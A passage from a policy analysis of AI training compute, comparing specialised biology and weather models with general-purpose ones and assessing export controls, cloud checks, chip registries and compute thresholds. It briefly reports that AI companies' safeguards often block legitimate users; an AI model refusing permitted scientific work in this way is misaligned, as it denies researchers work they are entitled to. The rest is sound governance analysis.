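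General-purpose AI may let more people use these tools. Teran reports that coding agents can now turn a researcher's broad instructions into working biological software, although AI companies' safeguards often block legitimate users too. Laboratory automation has advanced more slowly, and experts told Teran that it still can't handle the range of tasks a human scientist performs. Aharony accepts that practical skill and equipment may remain the main obstacles, in which case better biological models would add less to the danger.

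Few developers of biological models report any precautions. In Epoch AI's 2026 survey, 3.2% of all models, or about 38 of 1,196, had documented safeguards. The share was 35% among the 72 notable models, but leading general-purpose language models account for most of that. Of these, 95% had safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the other models in the database. Only 2.5% of all models had a documented risk assessment before release. Some models may pose too little risk to need one, so these figures don't show how many developers neglected a real danger.

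Evo 2 and ESMFold2 are among the exceptions. Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data, and found that the model performed poorly on such viruses as a result. Biohub assessed ESMFold2 and its other new models for risk before releasing them openly. On its own website, it restricts work on certain pathogens and toxins, though researchers with a legitimate need can apply for wider access. These restrictions don't apply to copies that people download and run. Epoch AI did not test how well any developer's safeguards work, and it warns that some are easy to remove once a model's weights are public.

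There is also little public evidence about which models would be dangerous without safeguards. Aharony argues that researchers have catalogued biological models by size, openness and reported precautions but have rarely measured what the models would enable someone to do. The number of weights is a particularly poor substitute for such measurements when a smaller model can outperform a larger one.

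## Why the requirements differ and whether the gap will last

A leading weather model takes at most a few dozen H100s for 90 days, while a leading language model takes tens of thousands. The main reason is that far more useful text exists than useful weather data. The breadth of the task and the amount of funding also matter, though the evidence for these two causes is weaker.

### Useful data

Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × data items, so a developer can use more compute by enlarging the model or training on more data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) estimated the best balance between the two by training more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Three ways of analysing the results all suggested that model size and data should grow at about the same rate.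 A small model soon gains little from more text, and a large one needs a lot of text to set its parameters well.

The team then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per weight. This took 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion = 5.9×10²³ operations. Chinchilla beat Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many weights, across a wide range of tests. Gopher had used about as much compute but a fifth as much text. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) notes that other teams have replicated the result, though the best ratio depends on the quality of the data.

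If the number of weights in a model grows in proportion to its training data, the compute needed to train it grows with the square of the data. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the largest known training sets held about 15 trillion tokens and the whole indexed web about 500 trillion, about 30 times as many. Training on the whole indexed web would justify a model about 30 times larger, which would take about 900 times as much compute to train.

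Weather data is much scarcer than text. The ERA5 weather record contains about 333,000 hourly snapshots of the atmosphere from 1979 to 2016. *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that divides each snapshot into 64,800 patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. That makes 22 billion patches, about 700 times fewer than the 15 trillion tokens of text.

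The next table shows how much compute one pass over each dataset would justify at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 items per weight.

| Data | Items | Weights | Compute (FLOP) | H100s for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, largest known sets in 2024 | 15 trillion tokens | 750 billion | 6.8×10²⁵ | 26,000 |
| DNA, as used for Evo 2 | 9.3 trillion letters | 465 billion | 2.6×10²⁵ | 9,900 |
| Proteins, one large recent collection | 659 billion amino acids | 33 billion | 1.3×10²³ | 50 |
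| Weather, ERA5 for 1979–2016 | 22 billion patches | 1.1 billion | 1.4×10²⁰ | 0.05 |

The ratio comes from the kind of data used in the first row only, so the estimates in the other rows are rough. A letter of DNA carries less information than a word, and each hour of weather data adds little to the hour before.

Developers can stretch scarce data by training on it several times. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) cites earlier research on text, which found that four passes over the same data work almost as well as one pass over four times as much fresh data. Further passes bring meaningful gains up to about the sixteenth, and none after about the fortieth. If four passes count as four times the data, they justify 16 times the compute. That would raise the protein row from 50 to about 800 H100s, more than the 91 to 410 used to train the largest protein language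 models.

Beyond that point, extra compute can make a model worse. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), researchers trained models on a fixed set of 200 million tokens and assumed compute was free. After enough passes over those tokens, the model's error began to rise. A model with 1.4 billion weights also did worse than one with 600 million, even after the researchers adjusted the training settings for each size.

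Subramanian and colleagues found a similar limit in weather models. They trained models of up to 457 million weights with 6×10¹⁶ to 6×10¹⁹ FLOP, and accuracy improved predictably. But the models from two larger runs, of 3×10²⁰ and 2.25×10²¹ FLOP, were less accurate than this trend predicted. The larger run passed over the data about 14 times, and its model did noticeably better on weather it had seen than on new weather, a sign of memorisation. Training it in a way that discourages memorising narrowed this difference but did not bring accuracy up to the predicted level. Even the larger run used less compute than one H100 supplies in 90 days.

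Fresh data, by contrast, can improve a model substantially. In *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran smaller experiments on five designs, including GraphCast and Aurora, without repeating the data. Training the Aurora design on ten times as much data cut its error by a factor of up to 3.2. For a fixed amount of compute, adding data helped more than adding weights. Huawei's Pangu-Weather gained little from extra weights when trained on 15 terabytes of data, but gained more with 30.

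The limit that Subramanian and colleagues found isn't absolute. Google's 2025 weather model took 10 to 20 H100s for 90 days, and Nvidia's FourCastNet 3 took 39. Google trained four separate networks, and developers often train a model to forecast several steps ahead, which takes more operations for each record. Even these runs are tiny compared with those for language models.

New data helps less when it resembles the old. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson, 2025) compared 14 models of the same design, each trained on a different year's version of a public protein database. Their ability to predict the effects of mutations went up and down, and it fell between 2018 and 2021 even though the database gained a billion sequences. Newer sequences were increasingly similar to existing ones. Laboratory measurements helped much more. The best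 model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with experimental results, which rose to 0.52 when the researchers also used a tenth of those results for training. Part of that gain may be overstated, because the training and test data could include different mutations at the same position.

A protein model from the Chinese company Tencent also shows how little extra compute can add on some tasks. The model has 650 million weights and took 2.8×10²¹ FLOP to train, or about one H100 for 90 days (Lin, Zhou and Zhou, 2026, *HyPLM Technical Report*). It predicted the effects of mutations as well as three larger models that took 6 to 83 times as much compute. ESMC, which took 83 times as much, was still better at filling in hidden amino acids.

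### Breadth of task and built-in structure

A narrow task needs fewer weights. GraphCast has 37 million, about 11,000 times fewer than Llama 3.1 405B. It only has to capture how the atmosphere changes, whereas a language model has to handle many languages, programming and a vast number of facts. Scarce data explains part of that difference, so translation is a fairer comparison because text is plentiful. *AI's Never Just One Thing* reports that Tencent's HY-MT, a translation model small enough to run on a phone, translates better than the best larger systems. A small model can still take a lot of training. Alibaba trained one with only 1.7 billion weights on 36 trillion tokens.

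Designers can also build known facts into a network so that it doesn't have to learn them. For example, if a molecule rotates, the forces on its atoms rotate with it. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) compares networks with this rule built in to ordinary ones. In a test that repeated 1% of the data 100 times, the networks with the built-in rule increased their lead as compute grew, even when the ordinary networks also trained on altered copies of the examples.

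Results from weather and proteins give weaker support for built-in structure. Subramanian and colleagues chose a standard transformer with few features specific to weather. It matched GraphCast, a more specialised design, after about six hours of training on 32 A100s, using less than a tenth of the compute they estimate for GraphCast. Latent Space makes a similar point about Biohub, whose near-standard transformer underlies ESMFold2, the leading protein-structure predictor. Built-in structure can save compute, but these examples show that a specialised model can be small or accurate with little built-in structure.

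### Money

Anyone can use a general-purpose model without knowing machine learning, so its developer can sell it to a huge number of people and spend more on training it. Video models also have a large potential market. Protein design has fewer customers, and much of its funding comes from governments and charities.

In October 2026, UW Medicine's *Institute for Protein Design receives AI computing power* announced that the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had granted computing power to this University of Washington institute. *UW protein institute led by Nobel winner unveils its first AI model* (Stiffler, 2026) reports that the institute's director, the Nobel laureate David Baker, called the grant "transformational". If one of the best-known groups in the field was short of chips, others probably are too.

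Money may also have limited Evo 2. By the text-based ratio, the Arc Institute and Nvidia had enough DNA data to justify about 12 times as much compute as they used. However, they may have doubted that a larger model would be worth the cost.

The weather experiments and Google's small training runs make scarce data the best-supported cause of the gap. Google DeepMind was using about 1.6 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, and Google has reason to improve its forecasts because they reach users of Search and Maps. Yet its 2025 weather model took at most 20 H100s for 90 days, and AlphaFold 3 took 18. Google could have afforded a thousand times as much computing power if it had expected a large improvement.

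But plentiful data doesn't always lead to large runs. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the internet held around 10 trillion seconds of video and perhaps as many images. Video models take thousands of chips, but Z-Image, a leading downloadable image model, took only 145 H100s for 90 days. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) distinguishes training limited by compute, by data and by model size. In those terms, weather and protein structure models are limited by data, while image developers could use more compute but may not need it to make a good product.

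### Could more data close the gap?

If data is the main limit, specialised training runs could grow quickly once more of it becomes available. Ten times as many measured protein structures could justify 100 times as much compute. AlphaFold 3's requirement would then rise from 18 to 1,800 H100s for 90 days, more than DeepSeek-V3's. But the main structure database was growing by only 6.5% a year in early 2024, and at that rate a tenfold increase would take 37 years. Faster growth will need new ways to measure protein structures.

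Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026) announced a $1.8 billion project to produce open biological datasets that would help models predict how cells respond to drugs and other changes. Biohub is contributing $500 million, mostly for new measurement technology, and the US Department of Energy is contributing more than $500 million over five years. Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta are adding a combined $300 million. The total includes more than $500 million that the US government had already spent on data the National Institutes of Health will contribute, so the new money is closer to $1.3 billion.

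The number of known protein sequences could also grow greatly. Spinner and colleagues cite an estimate that Earth has up to a trillion microbial species, most of which nobody has sequenced. Biohub trained ESMC on about 2.8 billion sequences, and the model improved steadily with more compute. New sequences from unfamiliar organisms should help training more than another billion close relatives of known proteins would.

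Laboratory automation is improving but is still inflexible. Teran describes a project in which OpenAI's GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments at Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, using the results of each round to plan the next. Experts told Teran that continuous cycles of designing molecules, testing them and retraining the model could become the most important development of the next two to five years.

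Weather models have less room to grow in this way, because the historical record lengthens by only about 2% a year. Developers can add other data, as Google did with satellite images for WeatherNext 3. They can also simulate weather, although a model trained only on simulations would inherit their errors. Simulation can require far more computing than training. Epoch AI notes that DeepMind used about 100 times as much compute to generate games for AlphaGo Zero, its Go-playing system, as to train the network.

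Synthetic data works best when a computer can check it, as in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI estimated that using synthetic data to train a larger model would roughly double the compute needed, because generating the data would take about as much compute as training on it. Checking is harder in biology, where someone usually has to make a protein to find out whether it works. Predicted structures have still proved useful, and both ESMFold2 and Tencent's model learned partly from them.

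Within a few years, the largest training runs for protein and cell models could therefore use thousands of H100s for 90 days, but weather models look less likely to grow that much. The smallest useful models would still need only a few chips, so the range of chip counts in specialised fields would widen. A developer could also use the new data to train a smaller, cheaper model.

### Will general-purpose models take over?

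General-purpose models already do some specialised work. GPT-4o generates images and recognises speech, and Google DeepMind built its game-playing agent SIMA 2 on Gemini. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has found that leading general-purpose models outperform human experts on its tests of biology knowledge and skills.

Doing better than a human on such a test doesn't mean a model can replace AlphaFold. *AI's Never Just One Thing* points out that a chatbot could in principle write out a protein's structure as text, but that training a separate model with a more suitable format is easier and more efficient. Purpose-built biology tools also still beat large DNA models on some tasks. When OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, to selected partners in April 2026, it connected the model to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. According to Teran,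 GPT-Rosalind beat OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.4 on six of eleven laboratory tasks.

The strongest evidence is for general-purpose models that operate specialised tools. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that two versions of Claude designed small proteins to attach to particular targets. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes the method. Claude received a 16,000-word guide to the work, a cloud computing budget and the names of the targets. It chose where each protein should attach, installed public design tools, ran them and ranked the results, with no human help on any design decision.

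Two outside laboratories then made and tested the proteins, and 354 of the 1,320 designs attached to their targets. Claude succeeded on 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable results. Its success rate was 23% to 35%, depending on the model and set-up, compared with a typical 10–15%. Adaptyv, one of the two laboratories, judged that Claude matched or exceeded human experts on many of the tasks.

Much of Claude's success came from its specialised tools. Wilke (2026), in *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem*, argues that the main advantage came from ESMFold2, which Anthropic instructed Claude to use for scoring designs. Shanehsazzadeh's own benchmark supports this, since ESMFold2 was better than AlphaFold 3 at picking out proteins that attach. The trial also had no comparison group of experts with the same tools and budget, so it doesn't show how much Claude itself added.

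Wilke also cites the biochemist Brandon Frenz's estimate that Claude used about 100 times more compute than necessary. Each single-target campaign could use up to 2,500 H100-hours in a day, or about 104 chips running all day, and cost up to $10,000. Frenz estimates that an expert could get similar results with about 25 H100-hours, or one chip running for a day. He is building a competing design platform, which gives him a reason to favour the direct approach. A small company could easily afford either amount of compute.

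Other groups are making such tools easier for AI agents to use. In *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta*, Teneggi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) connected a language model to established protein-design software, partly because newer machine-learning tools mostly handle only the standard amino acids. NVIDIA has packaged its biology models for agents and reports that this raised the share of tasks completed correctly from 60% to 100% in its own tests.

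Agents can also build specialised models. Tencent's research agent, Hyra 2.0, trained the 650-million-weight protein model that tied with much larger ones. Agents like this could let people with less expertise train small models, and the training itself would still need only a few chips.

If general-purpose models came to do a field's work themselves, the field's most capable models would need tens of thousands of chips to train instead of tens or hundreds. The risks would move to large clusters and the few companies that can afford them. If general-purpose models mainly acted as agents that use small models as tools, each model would need about as many chips as it does now, and the risk would depend on both the agent and the tools. In August 2026, Anthropic was withholding protein design from general users of Claude Fable 5, its most capable model at the time. That limits what people can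 do with Claude, but an expert can still download ESMFold2 and run it without an agent.

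## Why large training runs can be overseen and small ones cannot

The case for overseeing AI through its hardware, as Sastry and colleagues make it, comes down to three premises:

1. The most dangerous AI capabilities need very many chips.
2. Governments can detect, count and withhold large concentrations of chips.
3. Only a few organisations own such concentrations, and governments can hold them to rules.

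If all three claims are true, a government that oversees large clusters also oversees the most dangerous models. The first is in doubt because better methods or specialised models might produce a dangerous capability with few chips. The other two are about the clusters themselves and are much more convincing for 40,000 chips than for 40.

### What makes chips governable

A large cluster is easy to detect because it can cover several football fields and needs permits, cooling and a large power supply. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres in the world had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023.

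Chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can stop other people from using it, for example by unplugging it. Nobody can stop people from using a published algorithm. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, and failed.

Computing power can also be measured. At 75% utilisation, about the practical maximum, 40,000 H100s using 16-bit numbers can perform 2.3×10²⁶ operations in 90 days. An inspector who has counted the chips can therefore rule out a much larger run in that time without reading the owner's software.

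Governments can also act before chips reach a cluster, because few companies make them. Sastry and colleagues report that the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

### Power, cost and ownership by cluster size

A server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, according to Nvidia figures that Sastry and colleagues cite. Renting an H100 costs roughly $2 an hour, which is within the range of $1.50 to $3.00 that Denain and Wu used. For a 90-day run (2,160 hours):

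power = chips ÷ 8 × 10.2 kilowatts

rental cost = chips × 2,160 hours × $2

Forty chips therefore draw 5 × 10.2 = 51 kilowatts and cost 40 × 2,160 × $2 = $172,800. The table's fourth column gives the largest number of clusters of each size that could have existed in January 2026. It is calculated by dividing the world's stock of AI chips at that time, about 15 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's count, by the cluster size.

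| H100s | Power for servers | Rental cost for 90 days | Most clusters possible worldwide | Typical owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 51 kW | $170,000 | 375,000 | University groups, start-ups |
| 400 | 510 kW | $1.7 million | 37,500 | Research institutes, biotechnology companies, small cloud providers |
| 4,000 | 5.1 MW | $17 million | 3,750 | AI developers, cloud companies, national laboratories |
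| 40,000 | 51 MW | $170 million | 375 | The largest cloud companies and AI developers |

The power figures leave out cooling, storage and most networking. xAI's Colossus drew about 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 40,000 chips need 60 megawatts, which is as much as 50,000 American households use. Forty chips need 60 kilowatts, roughly what one rapid electric-car charger supplies.

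The last column is based on known examples because nobody has a full list of owners. The University of Washington trained RoseTTAFold on eight chips, Basecamp Research used 1,008 for EDEN, and DeepSeek used 2,048 for DeepSeek-V3. Amazon announced a cluster of 20,000 H100s in 2023. Owning a small cluster also matters less, because a group that can't afford to buy 40 chips can rent them.

In 90 days, 40 H100s could train Nvidia's weather model FourCastNet 3 or two models the size of AlphaFold 3. A cluster of 400 could almost train the largest version of the protein model ESM3. A cluster of 4,000 could train three models the size of DeepSeek-V3, and 40,000 could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

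### Export controls

American export controls apply even to single chips. Sending one H100 to China requires a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. Until January 2026, BIS normally refused such licences. It now considers applications for Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips case by case, subject to conditions in the Federal Register (2026).

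A company can ship to China at most half as many of a given chip as it ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The applicant must also list remote users from China, Russia and six other places. More powerful chips, such as Nvidia's GB200 and Rubin, don't qualify for this treatment.

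Few of the permitted chips now reach China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping them. Nvidia gave no reason, but Beijing had been restricting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. In November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. American export rules already treat Hong Kong as part of China, so Chinese policy was the remaining obstacle for those chips.

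Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also avoid the controls by renting chips in another country. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that export rules did not cover cloud computing. A rule that took effect on 19 November narrows this exemption. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on physical shipments.

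The new rule still works by controlling the chips. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies from China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit for "significant" as a total processing performance of 12 million. That total includes linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work across them.

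An H100 scores about 15,800 on this measure, so the limit is 12 million ÷ 15,800, or about 760 H100s. At 34% utilisation, they could perform 2×10²⁴ operations in 90 days. That is enough to train EDEN and almost enough for Evo 2, the largest biological model for which the number of training operations is known. The same chips could train DeepSeek-V3 in about five months. Under this rule, a Chinese company that rents chips abroad could therefore train nearly any specialised model outside video without a licence. It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the limit, and under 90 in the case of Rubin.

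The rule already seems to be having an effect above the limit. The research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At $2 an hour per chip, that would rent about 720,000 H100s for a year. Data centres that were already providing more than the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may respond by training models in China and running them overseas.

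### Customer checks by cloud providers

Banks have to verify their customers' identities, and cloud companies could do the same for anyone renting a large number of chips. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes two such proposals. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued that the United States should require these checks for advanced AI development. Heim and other colleagues suggested that cloud companies could also keep records, verify what customers report and enforce rules by ending customers' access.

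American export rules now require parts of this. Chinese buyers of H200s must screen remote users, and the November rule gives data-centre operators a strong reason to find out where a customer's parent company is headquartered. But these duties exist to keep chips from particular countries, and they don't require a cloud company to ask an American customer what it is training. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without a broader scheme, the US government can't know how Chinese organisations use computing power or get round existing rules.

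Checks on cloud customers work best when the customer rents thousands of chips. A 90-day rental of 4,000 H100s costs about $17 million, so the provider will usually negotiate a contract and know the customer well. It may barely notice someone who spends $170,000 on 40 chips, and that customer could use a front company or move to another provider. Checks probably become unreliable once a rental falls to somewhere in the hundreds of chips. A developer could also avoid the cloud by buying its own chips. Colossus's hardware cost about $35,000 per chip, so 40 chips at that price would cost $1.4 million.

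A cloud provider can learn little about a small project from even a reliable identity check. A biotechnology company renting 40 H100s might be designing medicines or something dangerous, and the provider would see the same customer, bill and use of chips in both cases. It would need to inspect the company's data or software to tell the difference.

### Chip registries and location checks

A registry would keep a current record of who owns each advanced chip. Sastry and colleagues discussed an international registry in 2024 as one possible policy. The main changes in the November 2026 rule don't include a general registry, but they do create a partial record. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Exporters don't need a licence when the final user is an American-owned company, but they must report the shipment.

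A location check tests whether a chip is where its owner says it is. A trusted server sends a coded question that only that chip can answer, then times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away by cable. The check can show that a chip is not on another continent, but it can't identify the building, and a slow reply might only mean a poor connection. The November rule's main changes don't require these checks either.

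Both methods could in principle track a single chip, so unlike customer checks, they don't fail at a particular cluster size. They are useful for spotting a missing shipment of 4,000 chips. But for a small training run, regulators can't learn anything about the model from a chip's owner and location. A registry might correctly list 40 H100s at a university and still give them no reason to investigate. It would also miss older or gaming chips unless the government extended it to ordinary computer equipment. One researcher trained the weather model Otter on a single A100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2020.

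### Data-centre reporting

Governments could require owners to declare large clusters. A 2023 US executive order required reports of very large training runs and of clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, which takes about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit speed. Even a cluster of 40,000 would have been exempt. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the United States has since relied mainly on export licences and voluntary arrangements for information about large AI projects.

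If a government required owners to report clusters of 4,000 or more H100s, an agency could handle the reports. The world's chips in January 2026 could have formed at most 3,750 such clusters, and the real number was far smaller because the biggest companies hold so many of the chips. With a limit of 40 chips, the agency might have to deal with hundreds of thousands of clusters, most of them in ordinary businesses and universities. An owner could also hide a cluster by not reporting it, and an inspector would have little chance of finding one that small.

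### Satellite and power data

Outsiders can find the largest sites without any reporting law. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images of a data centre in Inner Mongolia to estimate its size. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power the chips can draw. Analysts divide that power by the amount each chip needs to estimate the number of chips. Epoch AI combines this with company disclosures and information about which chips Huawei could obtain.

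Clusters that use only a few megawatts are much harder to identify from above. A cluster of 4,000 H100s needs 5 or 6 megawatts and can share a building with servers for websites and email, which also need cooling. A cluster of 40 chips has no distinctive features visible from above. Electricity records might help detect somewhat smaller clusters than overhead images can, but an extra 60 kilowatts, about what 40 chips use, could also come from a laboratory, a workshop or a car charger.

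Large sites can escape notice too. Sastry and colleagues warn that owners could put data centres underground or inside other industrial buildings. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity in public sources. A government could do better, because it can demand customs and electricity records. But neither images of a site nor its electricity bills show which model a cluster is training, so officials would still need information from the owner.

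### What the gap with China constrains

A government's ability to hold the owners of large clusters to rules depends on where the clusters are. The United States has about 75% of the AI supercomputer performance in the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, and China 15%. American officials can inspect a site in Tennessee if the law allows it, but they need Beijing's cooperation to inspect one in China. Without it, they have to rely on export controls and observation from a distance.

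Epoch AI has used observation to make useful estimates of a foreign company's computing power at Horinger, without access to the site. It estimates that the site has chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s, draws 170 megawatts for its computers and cost $6.4 billion. It expects Huawei to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents there by early 2028.

If Horinger has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the American site has about 1.16 million H100-equivalents. SpaceX planned 1.4 million, so the site was probably still incomplete. At 34% utilisation, Colossus 2 could finish a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about a month, while Horinger would need about 14 months, by which time the model might be out of date. Horinger's smaller capacity therefore constrains the very largest runs, but it matters much less at 10²⁶ FLOP, which Horinger could complete in weeks.

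For specialised models, the gap hardly matters. Horinger has enough chips for 95 simultaneous 90-day training runs the size of Evo 2's, or 4,500 the size of AlphaFold 3's. AsiaOne reports that several large Chinese internet companies have each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months. Any one of them could match Evo 2's training compute in 90 days with less than a tenth of those chips. A Chinese laboratory that wanted to build a better biological model would be more likely to run short of useful data than of chips.

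Even strict control of the largest clusters helps only while the developer controls the finished model. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy of a trained model may take only a few dozen chips. Someone who steals or downloads the weights of a model that took 40,000 chips to train can therefore run it on a cluster too small for most of these measures to cover. For this reason, Sastry and colleagues argue for oversight during training, before copies can spread.

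Cloud companies can still watch how people use models on their own services, but models with public weights can run outside the cloud. Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of trained models and found that the basic technology for 15 is already in commercial use. None was adequate against a capable government that runs the model itself.

### Smuggling

The strongest evidence against export controls is the number of chips that have already got through. AIAIAI.FYI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At Colossus's 1.5 kilowatts per chip, that would be about a million H100s, enough for 26 simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. This is one firm's estimate, and a national total doesn't show how many of the chips work together in any cluster. Still, a country with that many chips can assemble some large clusters.

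House Democrats are also scrutinizing enforcement. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that they are seeking records about a Singapore investigation involving Nvidia chips to learn whether American officials mishandled it.

Supporters of controls can reply that controls still limit supply even if some chips get through. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. If that is right, controls still make a large difference to how much AI China can develop and run. They are far less useful for preventing any particular training run, since forty H100s fit in five servers, which a smuggler could carry in a van.

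### Domestic chips

China can also make its own chips, which would weaken American control over supply. The main current limit on Huawei's output is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly three times to nine. Together, these gaps put Huawei's output of computing power at roughly 0.5% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1% in 2028.

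Smuggled memory would help Huawei, but not enough for it to catch up with Nvidia. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of memory in 2028, its total supply would be 11 times as large and would match Nvidia's. But Nvidia would get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so Huawei would still produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

Training on Chinese chips is also harder. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as unstable, poorly documented and buggy. It predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, but says they can train on domestic ones at extra cost. Meituan, a Chinese internet company, claims to have trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware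 Claims* questions whether this is technically plausible. If Meituan's claim is true, Chinese chips are already good enough to train a large general-purpose model.

Sites that use Huawei's chips are easier for outside observers to find, because they need more electricity and cooling for the same computing power. Horinger draws about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, compared with 1.3 for an actual H100 server. The extra power use doesn't help with small models, because Huawei already makes far more chips than a typical specialised training run needs.

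### Privacy and concentrated power

Oversight of chips can turn into surveillance of the people who use them. Finding a data centre isn't enough to identify a training run, so the data centre's owner would have to monitor customers' work and report on it. That could expose personal data and trade secrets. Sastry and colleagues suggest exempting small-scale computing, collecting as little information as possible, and developing ways to check workloads without revealing their contents.

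If officials exempt clusters of 40 chips from monitoring, they won't find a dangerous model that someone trains on one. But monitoring these clusters would require investigating a huge number of harmless users to find a few suspicious ones, and officials can't distinguish them just by counting chips. The tradeoff is much better for large clusters, since a handful of companies would each disclose a few facts about very large projects.

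Control over chips also gives power to whoever exercises it. A government could deny computing power to political opponents or favour certain companies, and strict rules could protect the largest developers from competition. To limit these dangers, Sastry and colleagues propose using the controls only for risks serious enough to justify acting in advance, regularly reviewing the list of controlled technology, and giving those affected procedural protection. For especially risky training runs, they also discuss requiring several parties to approve the use of the chips, so that none could decide alone.

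Recent American rules fall short of that standard. BIS introduced both the January and November 2026 rules without first asking for public comment, as export control law allows. Companies have 60 days to comment on the November rule, but it was already in force when the comment period began. The policy has also changed direction repeatedly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration stopped enforcing it that May, relaxed the limits on H200s in January 2026, and tightened the rules on remote access in November. A government can enforce rules on the owners of large clusters, but those rules may be changed or dropped while the data centres are still in use.

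## Compute thresholds in law and the dispute over where to set them

Lawmakers and regulators in the United States and Europe have mostly used compute thresholds of 10²³, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. At 34% utilisation, a developer would need 38, 3,800 or 38,000 H100s to reach them in 90 days. Renting those chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $165,000, $16.5 million or $165 million. The choice of threshold therefore determines whether a rule applies to university laboratories, well-funded start-ups or only the richest companies.

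### What a threshold is for

A regulator can't test every AI model for dangerous abilities, so it needs an easy way to choose which ones to examine. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is the best measure available for general-purpose models. Developers can estimate it before training begins, but they can test abilities only once they have a working model and count users only after release. A cloud company can check the figure without seeing its customer's code or data. Using more compute also costs more, so a high threshold spares small developers. A developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold will usually get a weaker model.

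Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for what a model can do and an even cruder one for the risk it poses. They want a compute threshold to work as a first filter. A developer whose model crosses it would have to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks, and the results would determine which safeguards the model needs. The regulator could require some precautions immediately but should lift them if the tests show they are unnecessary.

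They also see reasons to move a threshold in either direction. It may need to be lowered because better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less compute. Reasons to raise it are that cheaper chips bring smaller companies over the line and that experience may show models just above it to be harmless. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), by an expert group that advised the state, takes a similar view. It calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommends that governments be ready to replace the metric itself as well as the number.

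The case for compute thresholds relies on evidence from general-purpose models, whose errors fall predictably as training compute grows. Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks, and they leave those risks partly to other laws.

### Which operations count
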